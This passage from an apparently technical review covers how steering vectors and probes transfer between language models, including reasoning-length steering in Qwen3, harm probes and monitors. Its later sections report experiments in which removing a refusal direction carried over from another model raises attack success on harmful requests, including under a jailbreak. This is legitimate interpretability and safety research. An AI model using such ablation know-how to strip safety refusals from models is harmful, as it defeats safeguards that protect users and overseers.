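Lee and colleagues tested Emb2Emb, the method that uses only the models' output-token tables. They took vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and used them in the 8-billion-parameter model. The vectors covered seven behaviours: coordinating with other AIs, corrigibility (accepting changes to one's goals), hallucination, preferring short-term rewards, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. Each test question offered two answers, and the score was the probability that the model gave to the one showing the behaviour.

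In most cases, the transferred vectors followed trends similar to those of the native vectors as steering strength increased. "Refusal" has a narrower meaning here than in the work on harmful requests. For example, one question is whether there is a God, and the answer that counts as a refusal is that the model has no personal beliefs. A good result on this test is therefore not evidence that the direction for refusing dangerous requests transfers.

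Lee and colleagues subtracted toxicity vectors while GPT-2 models continued 1,199 prompts that tend to bring out toxic text, then scored the continuations with Perspective API, an automated toxicity rater. In most cases, vectors from another GPT-2 model again worked about as well as the model's own.

The transferred vectors are noisier than the originals, though. The tokens closest to the native toxicity vectors in GPT-2 Large and Medium include many swear words. After the move from Large to Medium, the closest tokens still include insults, but also "Redditor", "DEM" and a row of semicolons. Despite this noise, the transferred vectors still seem to work in the behaviour test.

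Both experiments compare the transferred vector against no steering and against the native vector, but not against a random direction. They also leave out Gemma 2, the model family that fits the method's assumption worst.

### From 1.7 to 235 billion parameters

The largest jump in size is in *VERS*, where Vitenko (2026) tried to shorten the reasoning of Qwen3 models. These models write out their thinking before they answer, and often doubt a result that is already correct, in paragraphs that begin with "Wait" or "Hmm".

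Vitenko built the direction in Qwen3-1.7B with a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one describes an activation in words and the other rebuilds the activation from the description. He took one solved competition problem and found 35 points where the model was about to express doubt. At each point he edited the description so that it predicted the next step of the solution instead. The steering direction is the difference between the activations rebuilt from the original and edited descriptions, averaged over the 35 points. Adding it at paragraph breaks makes the model doubt less. Training the autoencoder takes a lot of compute, which is why one would want to do it only once, on a small model.

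He used ridge regression to carry the direction into Qwen3 models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters. He tested the result on 400 questions from the MATH benchmark and 128 harder ones from mathematics competitions. At strength 1, the added vector is as long as the activation itself.

| Qwen3 model | Strength | Tokens saved, MATH | Accuracy change, MATH | Tokens saved, competitions | Accuracy change, competitions |
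|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B (source) | 1.0 | 30.2% | −2.1 points | 14.1% | −7.0 points |
| 8B | 0.75 | 31.9% | −0.1 | 11.1% | −3.2 |
| 30B | 0.75 | 30.2% | −0.6 | 11.6% | −5.4 |
| 235B | 1.5 | 35.1% | −0.8 | 22.5% | −5.6 |

The direction clearly has an effect in a model more than 100 times the size of its source. Random directions sent through the same maps made the replies 3.5–7% longer, so the map alone doesn't produce the shorter replies.

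The near-constant saving of 30–35% is less impressive because Vitenko tuned for it. For each larger model, he tried several strengths on separate development questions. He kept those that lowered accuracy by at most 1 point and at most doubled the share of replies that hit the length limit, then chose the one whose saving was closest to that of the 1.7B model. Without such tuning, the method can go wrong. At strength 2, the 235B model hit the length limit on 39% of its attempts at the competition problems.

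It is also hard to say how much of the native effect survives, because the larger models have no native version of this direction, and building one would require an autoencoder for each model. Vitenko instead compares the transferred direction with a different native one, the mean difference between activations before ordinary paragraphs and before "Wait" paragraphs. On MATH, the mean difference computed in the 8B model saved 26.7%, less than the transferred direction's 31.9%. But the autoencoder direction also beat the mean difference inside the 1.7B model, where no transfer was involved, so the gap reflects how the directions were built.

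In a like-for-like comparison, the mean difference carried from the 1.7B model into the 8B one saved 22.0%, or 82% of the 26.7% saved by the native version. On the competition problems, the transferred and native versions were nearly equal, at 8.7% and 8.8%.

Steering lowers accuracy mainly on hard problems. The three larger models answer 98–99% of the MATH questions correctly without steering, so MATH is a weak test of whether steering damages their reasoning. On the competition problems every model lost accuracy, and Vitenko could not show that larger models lose less in general. The source direction also lowers accuracy, and a transferred direction keeps its side effects, so the transfer didn't necessarily cause the loss.

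A simple instruction is also a strong alternative to steering. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, asking the 1.7B model to be concise saved 34.9% of tokens with almost no loss of accuracy. The steering direction saved 45.8% but lowered accuracy by 0.8 points.

### Across model families

All of these experiments transfer vectors within one family, whose models share a tokenizer and probably much of their training data, unlike models from different families.

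*Atlas-Alignment* moves steering vectors into a subject model from a "Concept Atlas", a reference space learned in a different model. Its best map, a Procrustes map, scored 5.6 points below native steering on the paper's faithfulness score, averaged over layers. Linear regression did worse and less consistently, which is surprising because it can fit any linear relationship, including a rotation. This extra freedom may lead it to fit noise when the paired data are limited.

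*Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* likewise reports that simple linear maps align concepts across models well enough to control behaviour. But according to *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) got mixed or negative results with affine maps and mainly used a nonlinear map.

Direct maps between models need a separate fit for each ordered pair, so five models require 20 fits. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, avoid this by projecting every model's activations into one shared coordinate space and moving behavioural directions through it.

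Sadeghi and Becker fitted the map on neutral sentences to keep it from learning the answer. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* instead splits its concepts into two sets, fits a rotation on one and steers with the other, with no test word sharing a stem with a fitting word.

### Why the scores do not fit on one scale

The four main within-family studies differ in what they score, how they choose the steering strength, and what they compare the transferred vector with.

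| Study | Score | How the strength was set | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Share of replies in the intended language | From the target's activations on text in that language | No steering, native vector |
| *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* | Judge's harmlessness rating; correlation of answer preferences | Range of strengths | Native vector |
| Lee and colleagues | Probability of the answer showing the behaviour; toxicity rating | Range of strengths for Llama 3, fixed multipliers for GPT-2 | No steering, native vector |
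| Vitenko | Tokens saved, with accuracy | Tuned for each model under an accuracy limit | No steering, random direction, a native direction of another kind |

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which one output beats another. According to *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026), a 2026 study by Agarwal summarises steering by a win rate at a chosen strength. A win rate counts narrow and overwhelming wins equally, so two vectors can have the same win rate and very different effects. It also depends on the opponent, since beating the unsteered model 70% of the time is easier than beating the native vector 70% of the time. Small gaps between win rates are often noise, because a win rate near 70% over 200 comparisons has a standard error of about 3 points.

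The recovered share of effect, the ratio $\rho$ of transferred to native effect, measures size but is unreliable when the native vector is weak, as the scores of Chen and colleagues show. They limit the ratio to between 0 and 1. In the 9B model, French scores 1 because the transferred vector produced it in 69% of replies and the native vector in 9%. Polish also scores 1, though each vector produced only about one Polish reply in 163. Romanian scores 1 with one reply from the transferred vector and none from the native one. Spanish scores only 0.86, although the transferred vector produced it in 69% of replies.

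The recovered share also depends on the steering strength used to measure it. Suppose the native vector changes a share $x^2/(1+x^2)$ of the replies at strength $x$, and the transferred vector needs twice the strength for the same effect. At strength 1, the native vector changes 50% of the replies and the transferred one 20%, so the recovered share is 0.4. At strength 4, they change 94% and 80%, and the share is 0.85. Both vectors can change nearly every reply at a high enough strength, so a researcher who tuned the strength separately for each would find no difference.

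Pinto found this problem in real measurements, though he compared two settings of the same model, not different models. He took a steering vector calibrated in ordinary chat and used it while the model worked as an agent, calling tools over several turns. He divided the vector's effect in the agent setting by its effect in chat. In all five cases that he could score, the ratio was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. For Llama-3.1-8B it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11. Pinto concludes that a ratio at one strength can't separate a change in how much steering the model needs from a change in how much steering can achieve. He is an independent researcher who used an automated AI research loop to run his experiments, so a replication would be useful, but the mathematical point doesn't depend on his data. It applies even more strongly across models, whose activations can differ in scale by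 a factor of thousands.

A side-effect budget limits how much damage steering may do. Researchers compare vectors within that limit so that none wins merely because it was applied more strongly. The budgets in use limit different kinds of damage. Sadeghi and Becker hold constant the change in the model's predictions on neutral text, while Vitenko limits the loss of accuracy on mathematics problems. A vector that spoils ordinary prose but leaves mathematics intact would do well under Vitenko's budget and badly under Sadeghi and Becker's. Chen and colleagues set no budget, and a language detector would accept French replies that made no sense.

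In Pinto's results for OLMo-2-7B, a vector meant to induce refusal had an almost complete effect in the agent setting at strength 30. At strength 43 the effect was gone, and only 2 of 200 replies were still coherent.

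## Does detecting a concept transfer better than changing it?

Detecting a concept probably transfers better than changing it, though the gap is clearer for some concepts than for others. Most transfer studies test either probes or steering vectors. Chen and colleagues transferred both, but they tested the probes on Pythia and GPT-2 models and the steering vectors on Gemma, so their results can't settle the question. Sadeghi and Becker transferred both between the same three chat models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and compared each with the target model's native direction.

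### Why the best probe is not the best steering vector

The mean difference ignores how much activations vary among texts of the same kind, while a good probe has to account for it. Suppose a model has two numbers per activation, and both are higher by 2 on average when a statement is true. Among true statements, and among false ones, the numbers are independent and normally distributed, with variance 1 for the first and 16 for the second. Scoring statements along the mean difference, (2, 2), gives an AUROC of about 0.75 because the second number adds so much noise. A probe that relies almost entirely on the first number reaches 0.93. But if the model's later layers use both numbers, adding that probe's direction to the activation barely changes the second one.

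The better probe in this example is the Fisher discriminant, which divides the mean difference $\Delta\mu$ by the variation within each group. Sadeghi and Becker built a continuous family of directions between it and the mean difference:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the groups, and $\lambda$ sets how far to ignore it. A small $\lambda$ gives a direction that avoids noisy dimensions, and a very large one gives the mean difference. $\lambda$ is measured in units of $\tau$, the average variance per dimension. In the example $\tau$ is 8.5, and $\lambda = \tau$ gives a direction proportional to (0.21, 0.08), which still favours the low-variance number but gives the noisy one more weight than a small $\lambda$ would. Real activations have more dimensions than there are texts to estimate $\Sigma$ from, so even a small $\lambda$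 doesn't give the true Fisher discriminant.

For truthfulness and sentiment in all three models, probes worked best near $\lambda = \tau$, with an AUROC of 0.96–0.98. Steering worked best with $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$, closer to the mean difference. The best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer.

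How much the wrong direction weakens steering depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the best probe steered 21–64% as strongly as the mean difference at the same level of side effects. For sentiment, it steered about as well, and directions between the two did 27–56% better than the mean difference. That gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma when Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for probing and steering, so it came largely from using different texts for the two.

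Other studies of single models also find that detection and control can work without each other, but not always in this way. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B handles conflicting instructions. The mean difference separated the cases best, but steering with it raised the paper's success score only from 0.13 to 0.16, while steering with the average of four trained probes raised it to 0.53. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) describes medical errors that a probe could detect but steering could not fix. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports the reverse, with a vector inducing tasks even where the model's output layer could not decode them from the activation.

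Detecting a concept and changing it are still related. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* found a strong correlation, across several model families, between how well simple statistics separate the two groups of texts and how well the mean difference steers. Some third property of a concept could cause both.

### What survives the move to another model

Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on neutral text and used the correct mapping rules for detection and steering. For each concept, they mapped the source model's probe and its mean difference separately into the target model. The table gives the performance of each transferred direction as a share of the native direction's, counting only AUROC above 0.5 for probes.

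| Source and target | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Llama to Gemma | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Qwen to Llama | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Qwen to Gemma | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma to Llama | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma to Qwen | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

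Probes kept 81–91% of their performance after transfer, while steering vectors kept 44–93%. Steering did worse than probing in 11 of the 12 cases. The exception was transferring sentiment from Llama to Qwen.

Gemma's mean difference can steer other models even though it is a poor probe in Gemma. When Sadeghi and Becker transferred it to Llama and Qwen as a probe, its AUROC was only 0.52–0.58, and steering with the transferred probe had almost no effect. When they instead transferred it by the rule for steering vectors, it steered Llama and Qwen 62–81% as strongly as those models' own mean differences.

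Reusing a probe as a steering vector in another model works worst for truthfulness. The source model's direction at $\lambda = \tau$, transferred with the steering rule, had only 15–56% of the effect of the target model's mean difference.

### How large is the gap?

Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance to count a share of 0.8 or more as strong transfer and a share below 0.5 as weak. By these rules, nine of the 12 cases are inconclusive, because the probe passed 0.8 but steering was between 0.53 and 0.72. Of the other three, only truthfulness from Llama to Gemma had strong probe transfer and weak steering transfer, while two sentiment cases had strong transfer of both kinds. Sadeghi and Becker therefore describe the result as a tendency in three models. The cases also overlap, since each model takes part in four of the six pairs, so 11 out of 12 is much weaker evidence than 11 independent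 successes would be.

The probe shares are also flattering, because AUROC can't go above 1 and the native probes are already close to it. A measure without this ceiling is $d'$, the distance between the two groups' average scores divided by the spread within a group. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, then

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A native probe with an AUROC of 0.97 has a $d'$ of 2.66. If a carried probe loses a third of that, its AUROC is still 0.895, which counts as 84% of the above-chance performance.

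On the $d'$ scale, the transferred probes kept 65–79%. They still beat steering in all six truthfulness cases, but in only three of the six sentiment cases. So the evidence that detection transfers better than steering is good for truthfulness and weak for sentiment.

The lost third matters a lot for a monitor, which has to keep false alarms rare. Suppose an operator sets the alarm threshold so that 1% of ordinary texts trigger it. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the native probe in the example would catch about 63% of the positive cases and the transferred probe about 29%. A transferred probe can therefore keep 84% of the above-chance AUROC and still lose more than half of the detections.

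The maps may explain some of the loss in steering, since they fit the texts about truthfulness and sentiment much worse than neutral text. Consistent with this, they fit sentiment texts better than truthfulness texts, and steering transferred better for sentiment. But within truthfulness, the opposite held. The maps into Gemma predicted the most variation in the target's activations (25–26%) and gave the weakest steering, while the map from Gemma to Qwen predicted the least (13%) and gave the strongest. The fit is an average over the whole activation, so it may show little about how well a map preserves the one direction used for steering.

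Errors in the map affect probes too, so they can explain the gap only if they hurt steering more, which is plausible. An error in a probe adds noise to its scores, which may still rank most texts correctly. An error in a steering vector pushes the model in an irrelevant direction, causing side effects that count toward the fixed limit. Steering also depends on how every later layer responds, while a probe depends only on the activation it reads. The experiments don't show which of these reasons matters most.

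### Steering toward "I don't know"

The gap is wider in the abstention experiment. Sadeghi and Becker asked each model 4,000 short factual questions from PopQA, whose subjects range from famous to obscure, and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. They labelled a question "unknown" if neither the model's most likely answer nor any of five sampled answers was correct. The models abstained on 57–78% of the questions, so the mean difference for "unknown" mainly separates questions the model will decline from questions it will get right.

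Within each model, steering mainly affected uncertain errors, the wrong answers that varied between samples. Abstention rose by only 2–5 percentage points on confident errors, which the model repeated in at least four of five samples. On questions the models had answered correctly, abstention rose by 7 points for Llama, 3 for Qwen and 1 for Gemma.

The table shows the results of transfer between models. The last three columns give the percentage-point rise in abstention on the target model's uncertain errors, with every vector set to produce the same side effect.

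| Source and target | Share of probe performance kept | Carried vector | Native vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 0.92 | 12 | 30 | 9 |
| Llama to Gemma | 0.92 | 10 | 18 | 1 |
| Qwen to Llama | 0.89 | 13 | 44 | 7 |
| Qwen to Gemma | 0.91 | 7 | 18 | 1 |
| Gemma to Llama | 0.95 | 14 | 44 | 7 |
| Gemma to Qwen | 0.96 | 24 | 30 | 9 |

After transfer, the probes kept 89–96% of their above-chance AUROC, while the steering vectors had 30–79% of the native effect. The native probes' AUROC was 0.92–0.94 here, further from the ceiling, and probes still transferred better in all six cases on the $d'$ scale.

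If anything, the steering shares are too high, because they don't subtract the effect of a random vector, whereas the probe share subtracts chance performance. Llama's vector raised Qwen's abstentions by 12 points, and a random vector raised them by 9. After subtracting the random effect from the effects of both the carried and native vectors, the carried vector retains roughly 14–71% of the native effect.

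The models agreed only moderately on which questions they couldn't answer, which makes the probes' success more surprising. The probes may have succeeded because obscure subjects are hard for every model. A probe that mostly detects obscurity would then transfer well without tracking the gaps in a particular model's knowledge.

A vector transferred from another model can also work while pointing away from the target model's own vector. Qwen's "unknown" vector had a cosine of −0.36 with Gemma's but still raised abstention in Gemma by 7 points. Sadeghi and Becker saw the same with sentiment. They attribute this to most of Gemma's mean difference lying along dimensions unrelated to the concept. For sentiment, the cosine between the transferred and native directions was positive everywhere except at the mean-difference end of the family of directions.

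### Probes in small models of one family

Chen and colleagues had earlier transferred probes from the 70-million-parameter Pythia model to the 160-million-parameter one, using eight yes-or-no classification datasets. For each dataset, they picked between 1 and 50 SAE features whose average strength in the smaller model differed most between positive and negative texts, and trained a classifier on those strengths. They then mapped the larger model's activations into the smaller model's space and applied the same features and classifier.

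On average, the reused classifier did much better than one built on random features, but it did badly on the datasets about programming code and language. Retraining it on the larger model, with the same transferred features, made it almost match a classifier built on the larger model's own SAE features, including on code and language. So the transferred features still held the information, but the old classifier no longer combined them correctly. Experiments on GPT-2 gave similar results. The poor results on code and language may come from the web pages used to fit the maps, which may also explain why steering vectors for rarer languages failed to transfer in Gemma.

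They also trained an ordinary probe on the smaller model's whole activations and applied it to the larger model's mapped activations. It was about as accurate as a probe trained directly on the larger model. This is good transfer, but both models are very small and share a tokenizer and training data.

### Steering vectors built from their effect

Steering can transfer between model families. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* computes each word's vector from the model's derivatives instead of from mean differences. The vector is the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. A rotation fitted on 6,000 words successfully mapped the vectors of 300 other words between 17 base models from five families.

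The researchers then compared how carried and native vectors shifted the probabilities of about 2,500 other words. Pushing a model toward "dog", for instance, should raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". The two sets of shifts correlated at 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in the late layers. With the best linear map, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.78.

These vectors may transfer well because they are defined by what the model does with them, whereas a mean difference includes anything that happens to differ between two sets of texts. The correlations measure the pattern of the effects, not their size, so they can't be compared with the 44–93% for mean differences. Producing a word is also a simpler behaviour than telling the truth or admitting ignorance.

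### Monitors and interventions

A monitor only has to read the target model, so transferring a probe is enough. The probe's mistakes cause missed cases or false alarms but don't change what the model does. The operator still needs some data from the target to reset the alarm threshold. Ordinary unlabelled text is enough to set a chosen rate of false alarms, but measuring how many real cases the probe misses takes labelled examples. A transferred probe should also beat simpler signals that need no transfer. On PopQA, the uncertainty in the first word of the answer identified "unknown" questions as well as Qwen's own probe did, though it was worse in Llama and Gemma.

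Good probe transfer isn't enough to justify an intervention, which has to change the target model's behaviour. A transferred vector with half the effect of a native one must be applied more strongly to get the same result, which causes more side effects. Anyone transferring a steering vector therefore has to measure both its effect on the behaviour they want to change and its side effects in the target model.

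## Is refusal encoded in the same way in different models?

Refusal is similar enough across models that a direction from one can often control it in another, even when the two models pass information between tokens in different ways. It is less clear whether they encode refusal in the same way, because most of the evidence comes from Bosco and Srinivasan, who fitted their maps between models on harmful and harmless prompts. Such a map can learn the target model's refusal direction from the target itself.

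### Models with little or no attention

A transformer uses attention to combine the current token with earlier ones. Bosco and Srinivasan used two transformers, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and several models that combine tokens in other ways.

Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model, has no attention. It keeps a fixed-size running summary and updates it at every token, using a step size computed from the token to set how much the summary changes. According to *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), each Mamba layer also has a convolution, a filter that blends in the preceding tokens. RWKV-6 also uses a running summary instead of attention, and it mixes each token's activation with the previous token's. Zamba2 is a hybrid in which most of the 81 layers are Mamba layers and 13 use attention.

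All of these models still have a residual stream, to which each layer adds its output, so researchers can compute a refusal direction in any of them in the usual way. Copying the direction unchanged can work between versions of one model, but not here. Before mapping, the source model's refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.01 with the target model's.

### Why add a rotation to the flexible map?

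Bosco and Srinivasan first fitted a ridge regression from one model's activations to the other's, mostly on 250 prompts that both models had read. With so few prompts, the map has a built-in bias. If $h_B(x_i)$ is the target's activation on prompt $i$, the algebra of ridge regression gives, for any source vector $v$,

$$Mv = \sum_{i=1}^{250} a_i\, h_B(x_i)$$

where the weights $a_i$ depend on $v$ and on the source's activations. Every vector that comes out of the map is therefore a mixture of the target's own activations on harmful and harmless prompts. If harmfulness is a large part of what varies among those prompts, even a meaningless vector will tend to come out pointing partly along the target's refusal direction.

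After mapping, random directions from the source model had cosines of up to 0.515 with the target model's refusal direction. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.016.

To limit this freedom, Bosco and Srinivasan added a Procrustes map, but a rotation can still turn any single direction onto any other. A rotation in 4,096 dimensions also has about 8.4 million adjustable numbers, half as many as an unrestricted matrix. The 250 prompts can determine the rotation in at most 250 of those dimensions. In the rest, infinitely many rotations fit equally well, so the experiments test only a small part of the claim that one rotation aligns the two models' spaces.

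Bosco and Srinivasan's result is evidence for a rotation combined with a stretch, not a rotation alone, because they rescaled every coordinate in both models to a common spread before fitting the map. This stretches some coordinates more than others, but it is reasonable because a few large coordinates would otherwise dominate the fit. With the rescaling, the transferred refusal direction had a cosine of 0.998 with Falcon-Mamba's own. Without it, the cosine was 0.68 for the direction from Llama and 0.35 for the one from Mistral, and removing either direction barely changed Falcon-Mamba's behaviour.

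### Detecting harm across architectures

A harm probe trained on Llama and rotated into Falcon-Mamba reached an AUROC of 1.00, the same as Falcon-Mamba's own probe. It also reached 1.00 on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with matching structure and wording. A probe given only such surface features scored 0.54 on matched prompts, so the harm probe must be detecting something about the content.

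Fitting the rotation on mismatched prompts, the control described earlier, lowered the AUROC to 0.33. The same control lowered it from 1.00 to 0.43 for RWKV-6 and from 1.00 to 0.52 for Zamba2.

This control also pairs some harmful prompts with harmless ones. A stricter control would pair each prompt with a different one from the same group, harmful with harmful and harmless with harmless. If the probe still transferred, matching prompts by group would be enough to fit the map.

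Scores of 1.00 also can't show differences, so Bosco and Srinivasan made the test harder by holding out categories of harm. They took the prompts from XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe requests with similar wording that sorts the unsafe ones into eight categories, such as privacy and discrimination. They fitted the probes and the rotation on seven categories, tested on the eighth, and repeated this with each category held out.

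The transferred probe and Falcon-Mamba's own probe both averaged 0.95. The transferred probe also did better than one transferred with a mismatched rotation in all eight categories, whether it came from Llama or Mistral. On discrimination, the hardest category, the transferred probe scored 0.75 and Falcon-Mamba's own probe scored 0.78. The two probes' scores correlated at 0.99 across categories.

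This is good evidence that the transferred probe generalises as well as the native one. But the correlation of 0.99 doesn't rule out that the map merely found the target's own refusal direction. Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that it does, because such a map wouldn't contain information about which categories are hard for the target. However, the map would produce a near-copy of the target's probe, which would do poorly on the same categories.

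Their test with very few labelled prompts is better evidence of real transfer between models, because the transferred direction detected unseen kinds of harm slightly better than a direction computed in the target model from the same prompts.

A probe that detects harmful prompts doesn't show how a model encodes refusal. Codestral-Mamba, a code model with little safety training, rarely refuses anything. A probe on its activations separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 1.00, but amplifying the mean difference in activations between the two groups never made the model refuse at any strength that left its text coherent. The model represents harm but has almost no refusal behaviour for that direction to control.

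### Removing the transferred direction

To test refusal itself, Bosco and Srinivasan removed a direction from the target's activations and measured how often the model then answered harmful requests. They used 200 requests per condition and judged the replies with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier. The table gives the attack success rate with the flexible map.

| Source and target | Nothing removed | Native direction removed | Transferred direction removed | Random direction removed |
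|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 9.0% |
| Mistral to Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama to Falcon3-Mamba | 0.0% | 42.0% | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba to Llama | 2.5% | 50.5% | 79.0% | 8.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba to Mistral | 26.5% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 27.0% |
| Falcon3-Mamba to Llama | 2.5% | 51.5% | 55.5% | 2.5% |

Removing Llama's refusal direction from Falcon-Mamba raised attack success by 26 percentage points, which is 84% of the 31-point increase from removing Falcon-Mamba's own direction. With 200 requests, the 5-point gap is about one standard error. In Falcon3-Mamba, a state-space model trained separately from Falcon-Mamba, Llama's direction had 61% of the effect of the model's own direction.

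In the two transformers, the transferred direction had a larger effect than the native one. In those cases, 77–100% of replies passed a coherence check with the transferred direction, compared with 93–100% with the native one. Some of the difference in effect may therefore come from incoherent replies that the judge scored as harmful.

For the last column, it matters that Bosco and Srinivasan removed any refusal component from the mapped random directions, as described above. In an earlier version of the control without that step, random directions also affected Mistral enough to make the result look non-specific.

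With a rotation instead of the flexible map, removing the directions transferred from Llama and Mistral raised Falcon-Mamba's attack success rate to 44.0% and 45.0% respectively, slightly above the 41.5% from removing its own direction. All of the replies were coherent. The rotated directions had cosine similarities of 0.998 with Falcon-Mamba's own, so removing them was bound to have almost the same effect. The behavioural result therefore adds little evidence beyond the cosines, and how the rotation produced such a close match remains an open question.

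With maps fitted on neutral text, Sadeghi and Becker got cosines of at most 0.81 for truthfulness and sentiment, which may be harder to align than refusal. Still, a refusal cosine this close to 1 is what we would expect if fitting the map on harmful and harmless prompts had given it information about the target's direction.

Bosco and Srinivasan report the rotation result only for targets that aren't pure transformers. When they rotated Falcon-Mamba's direction into Mistral, attack success was 92.5% by the judge's scoring, but only 3% of the replies were coherent, so they rightly don't count this result as evidence.

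### Where the effect is weaker

The evidence from RWKV-6 and from Zamba2's attention layers is weaker. Every direction in the next table is a Llama direction transferred by rotation. The RWKV-6 and Zamba2 figures combine three runs with different prompts and random directions.

| Target | Nothing removed | Transferred direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
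| RWKV-6 | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, Mamba layers | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention layers | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

In RWKV-6, removing a random direction had more than half the effect of removing the transferred direction. The difference is larger than chance would explain, but much of the total effect may come from disturbing the model in any way.

The size of the gap also depends on how the replies are scored. RWKV-6 often apologized and then answered the request. A search for refusal phrases near the start of each reply counted these as refusals, and found no refusal in 28.3% of replies with the transferred direction removed and 0.7% with the random one removed. Two human raters found harmful help in 61% of 28 replies for the transferred direction and 6% of 17 for the random one. If the raters are right, the judge overstated harmful help in the random control and the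 transfer is more specific than the table suggests, but 17 replies are too few to be confident.

For Zamba2's attention layers, the difference between 16.7% and 8.9% is not statistically decisive, even with 180 requests per condition. The human sample was no clearer, with 2 of 14 replies against 1 of 15. The model's Mamba layers gave a very large effect, so the test did work in Zamba2. Bosco and Srinivasan suggest that most of the refusal signal sits in the Mamba layers because there are more of them, but they didn't test this directly.

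Both RWKV-6 and Zamba2-7B are also single models with no second version on which to repeat the causal test.

Sharing an architecture doesn't guarantee good transfer either. Sudakov and colleagues transferred refusal steering from the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model to other transformers and measured attack success on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Their method reached 89% and 84% in two larger Llama models, but only 20% and 29% in two Qwen models, with large differences between runs. They tuned the steering strength for the target's own direction rather than the transferred one, which may have hurt some pairs more than others. Matching layers by relative depth gave 52% in one of the Qwen models and under 3% in the other, so the map probably caused at least some of the failures. Differences between model families may matter as much as the difference between attention and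 a running summary.

### Where to estimate the direction

Bosco and Srinivasan also found that a refusal direction works better when they estimate it in a layer's own output, before that output joins the residual stream. They tested this by adding the direction to the model's activations to strengthen refusal whenever a harm probe flagged a prompt. They measured attack success on 100 harmful requests wrapped in a standard jailbreak. Without the added direction, this jailbreak succeeds about 98% of the time in both Falcon-Mamba and Mistral.

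| Direction estimated in | Direction added to | Falcon-Mamba | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer output | Layer output | 6% | 15% |
| Layer output | Residual stream | 6% | 23% |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 100% | 48% |

Within each model, every row uses a push of the same absolute size. The residual stream's activations are about 8 times as long as the layer output's in Falcon-Mamba and 28 times as long in Mistral, so a push scaled to the residual stream would be far larger than one scaled to the layer output.

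The two identical figures for Falcon-Mamba are a matter of arithmetic. If $s$ is the residual stream, $y$ the layer's output and $\alpha u$ the push, then

$$s + (y + \alpha u) = (s + y) + \alpha u$$

A Mamba layer adds only one output to the residual stream, so later layers receive the same sum whether the push is applied to that output or at the end of the layer. Mistral is a more informative test because each of its layers has a feed-forward part that runs after attention. A push to the attention output reaches that part, while a push at the end of the layer does not. The results were 15% and 23%, with overlapping confidence intervals, so the location made little difference at this strength. At other strengths, either location could give the higher result.

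Changing where they estimated the direction made a much bigger difference. Falcon-Mamba scored 100% because its replies had collapsed into repetitive text, which the judge counted as compliance, not because the jailbreak worked every time.

A direction from the residual stream could also work at lower strengths. In Llama, it reduced attack success from 27.5% to 7.5% on 40 requests, and every reply was coherent. Arditi and colleagues also used directions from the residual stream to control refusal in 13 models. So the advantage of the layer output is probably that it works over a wider range of strengths.

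For the transfers into RWKV-6 and Zamba2, Bosco and Srinivasan took Llama's refusal direction from its residual stream, and the mapped version still controlled refusal at most of the target sites. Their rule about layer outputs therefore seems to apply to the target model, not the source. If the map mostly rebuilds the target's own direction, it would matter little where in the source model the direction was taken from.

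They don't claim to know why layer outputs work better. The reason may be that the mean difference in the residual stream also includes everything else that earlier layers wrote differently for harmful and harmless prompts. They did show that the layer doesn't have to move information between tokens, because in transformers a direction estimated in the feed-forward output, which handles each token separately, also strengthened refusal.

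A part of a model can carry information about harm without having much effect on refusal. In Falcon-Mamba, a probe on the step size, which sets how much each token changes the model's running summary of the text, detected harm in matched prompts with an AUROC of 0.95. Replacing the step size with a constant barely changed the refusal rate, which was 96% of 24 replies compared with 92% before.

### One direction or several?

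All of these experiments transfer one refusal direction, but refusal may not be a single direction in either model. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues trained directions to control refusal in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, instead of computing a mean difference. They found the cones of refusal directions mentioned earlier, each built from several orthogonal basis vectors.

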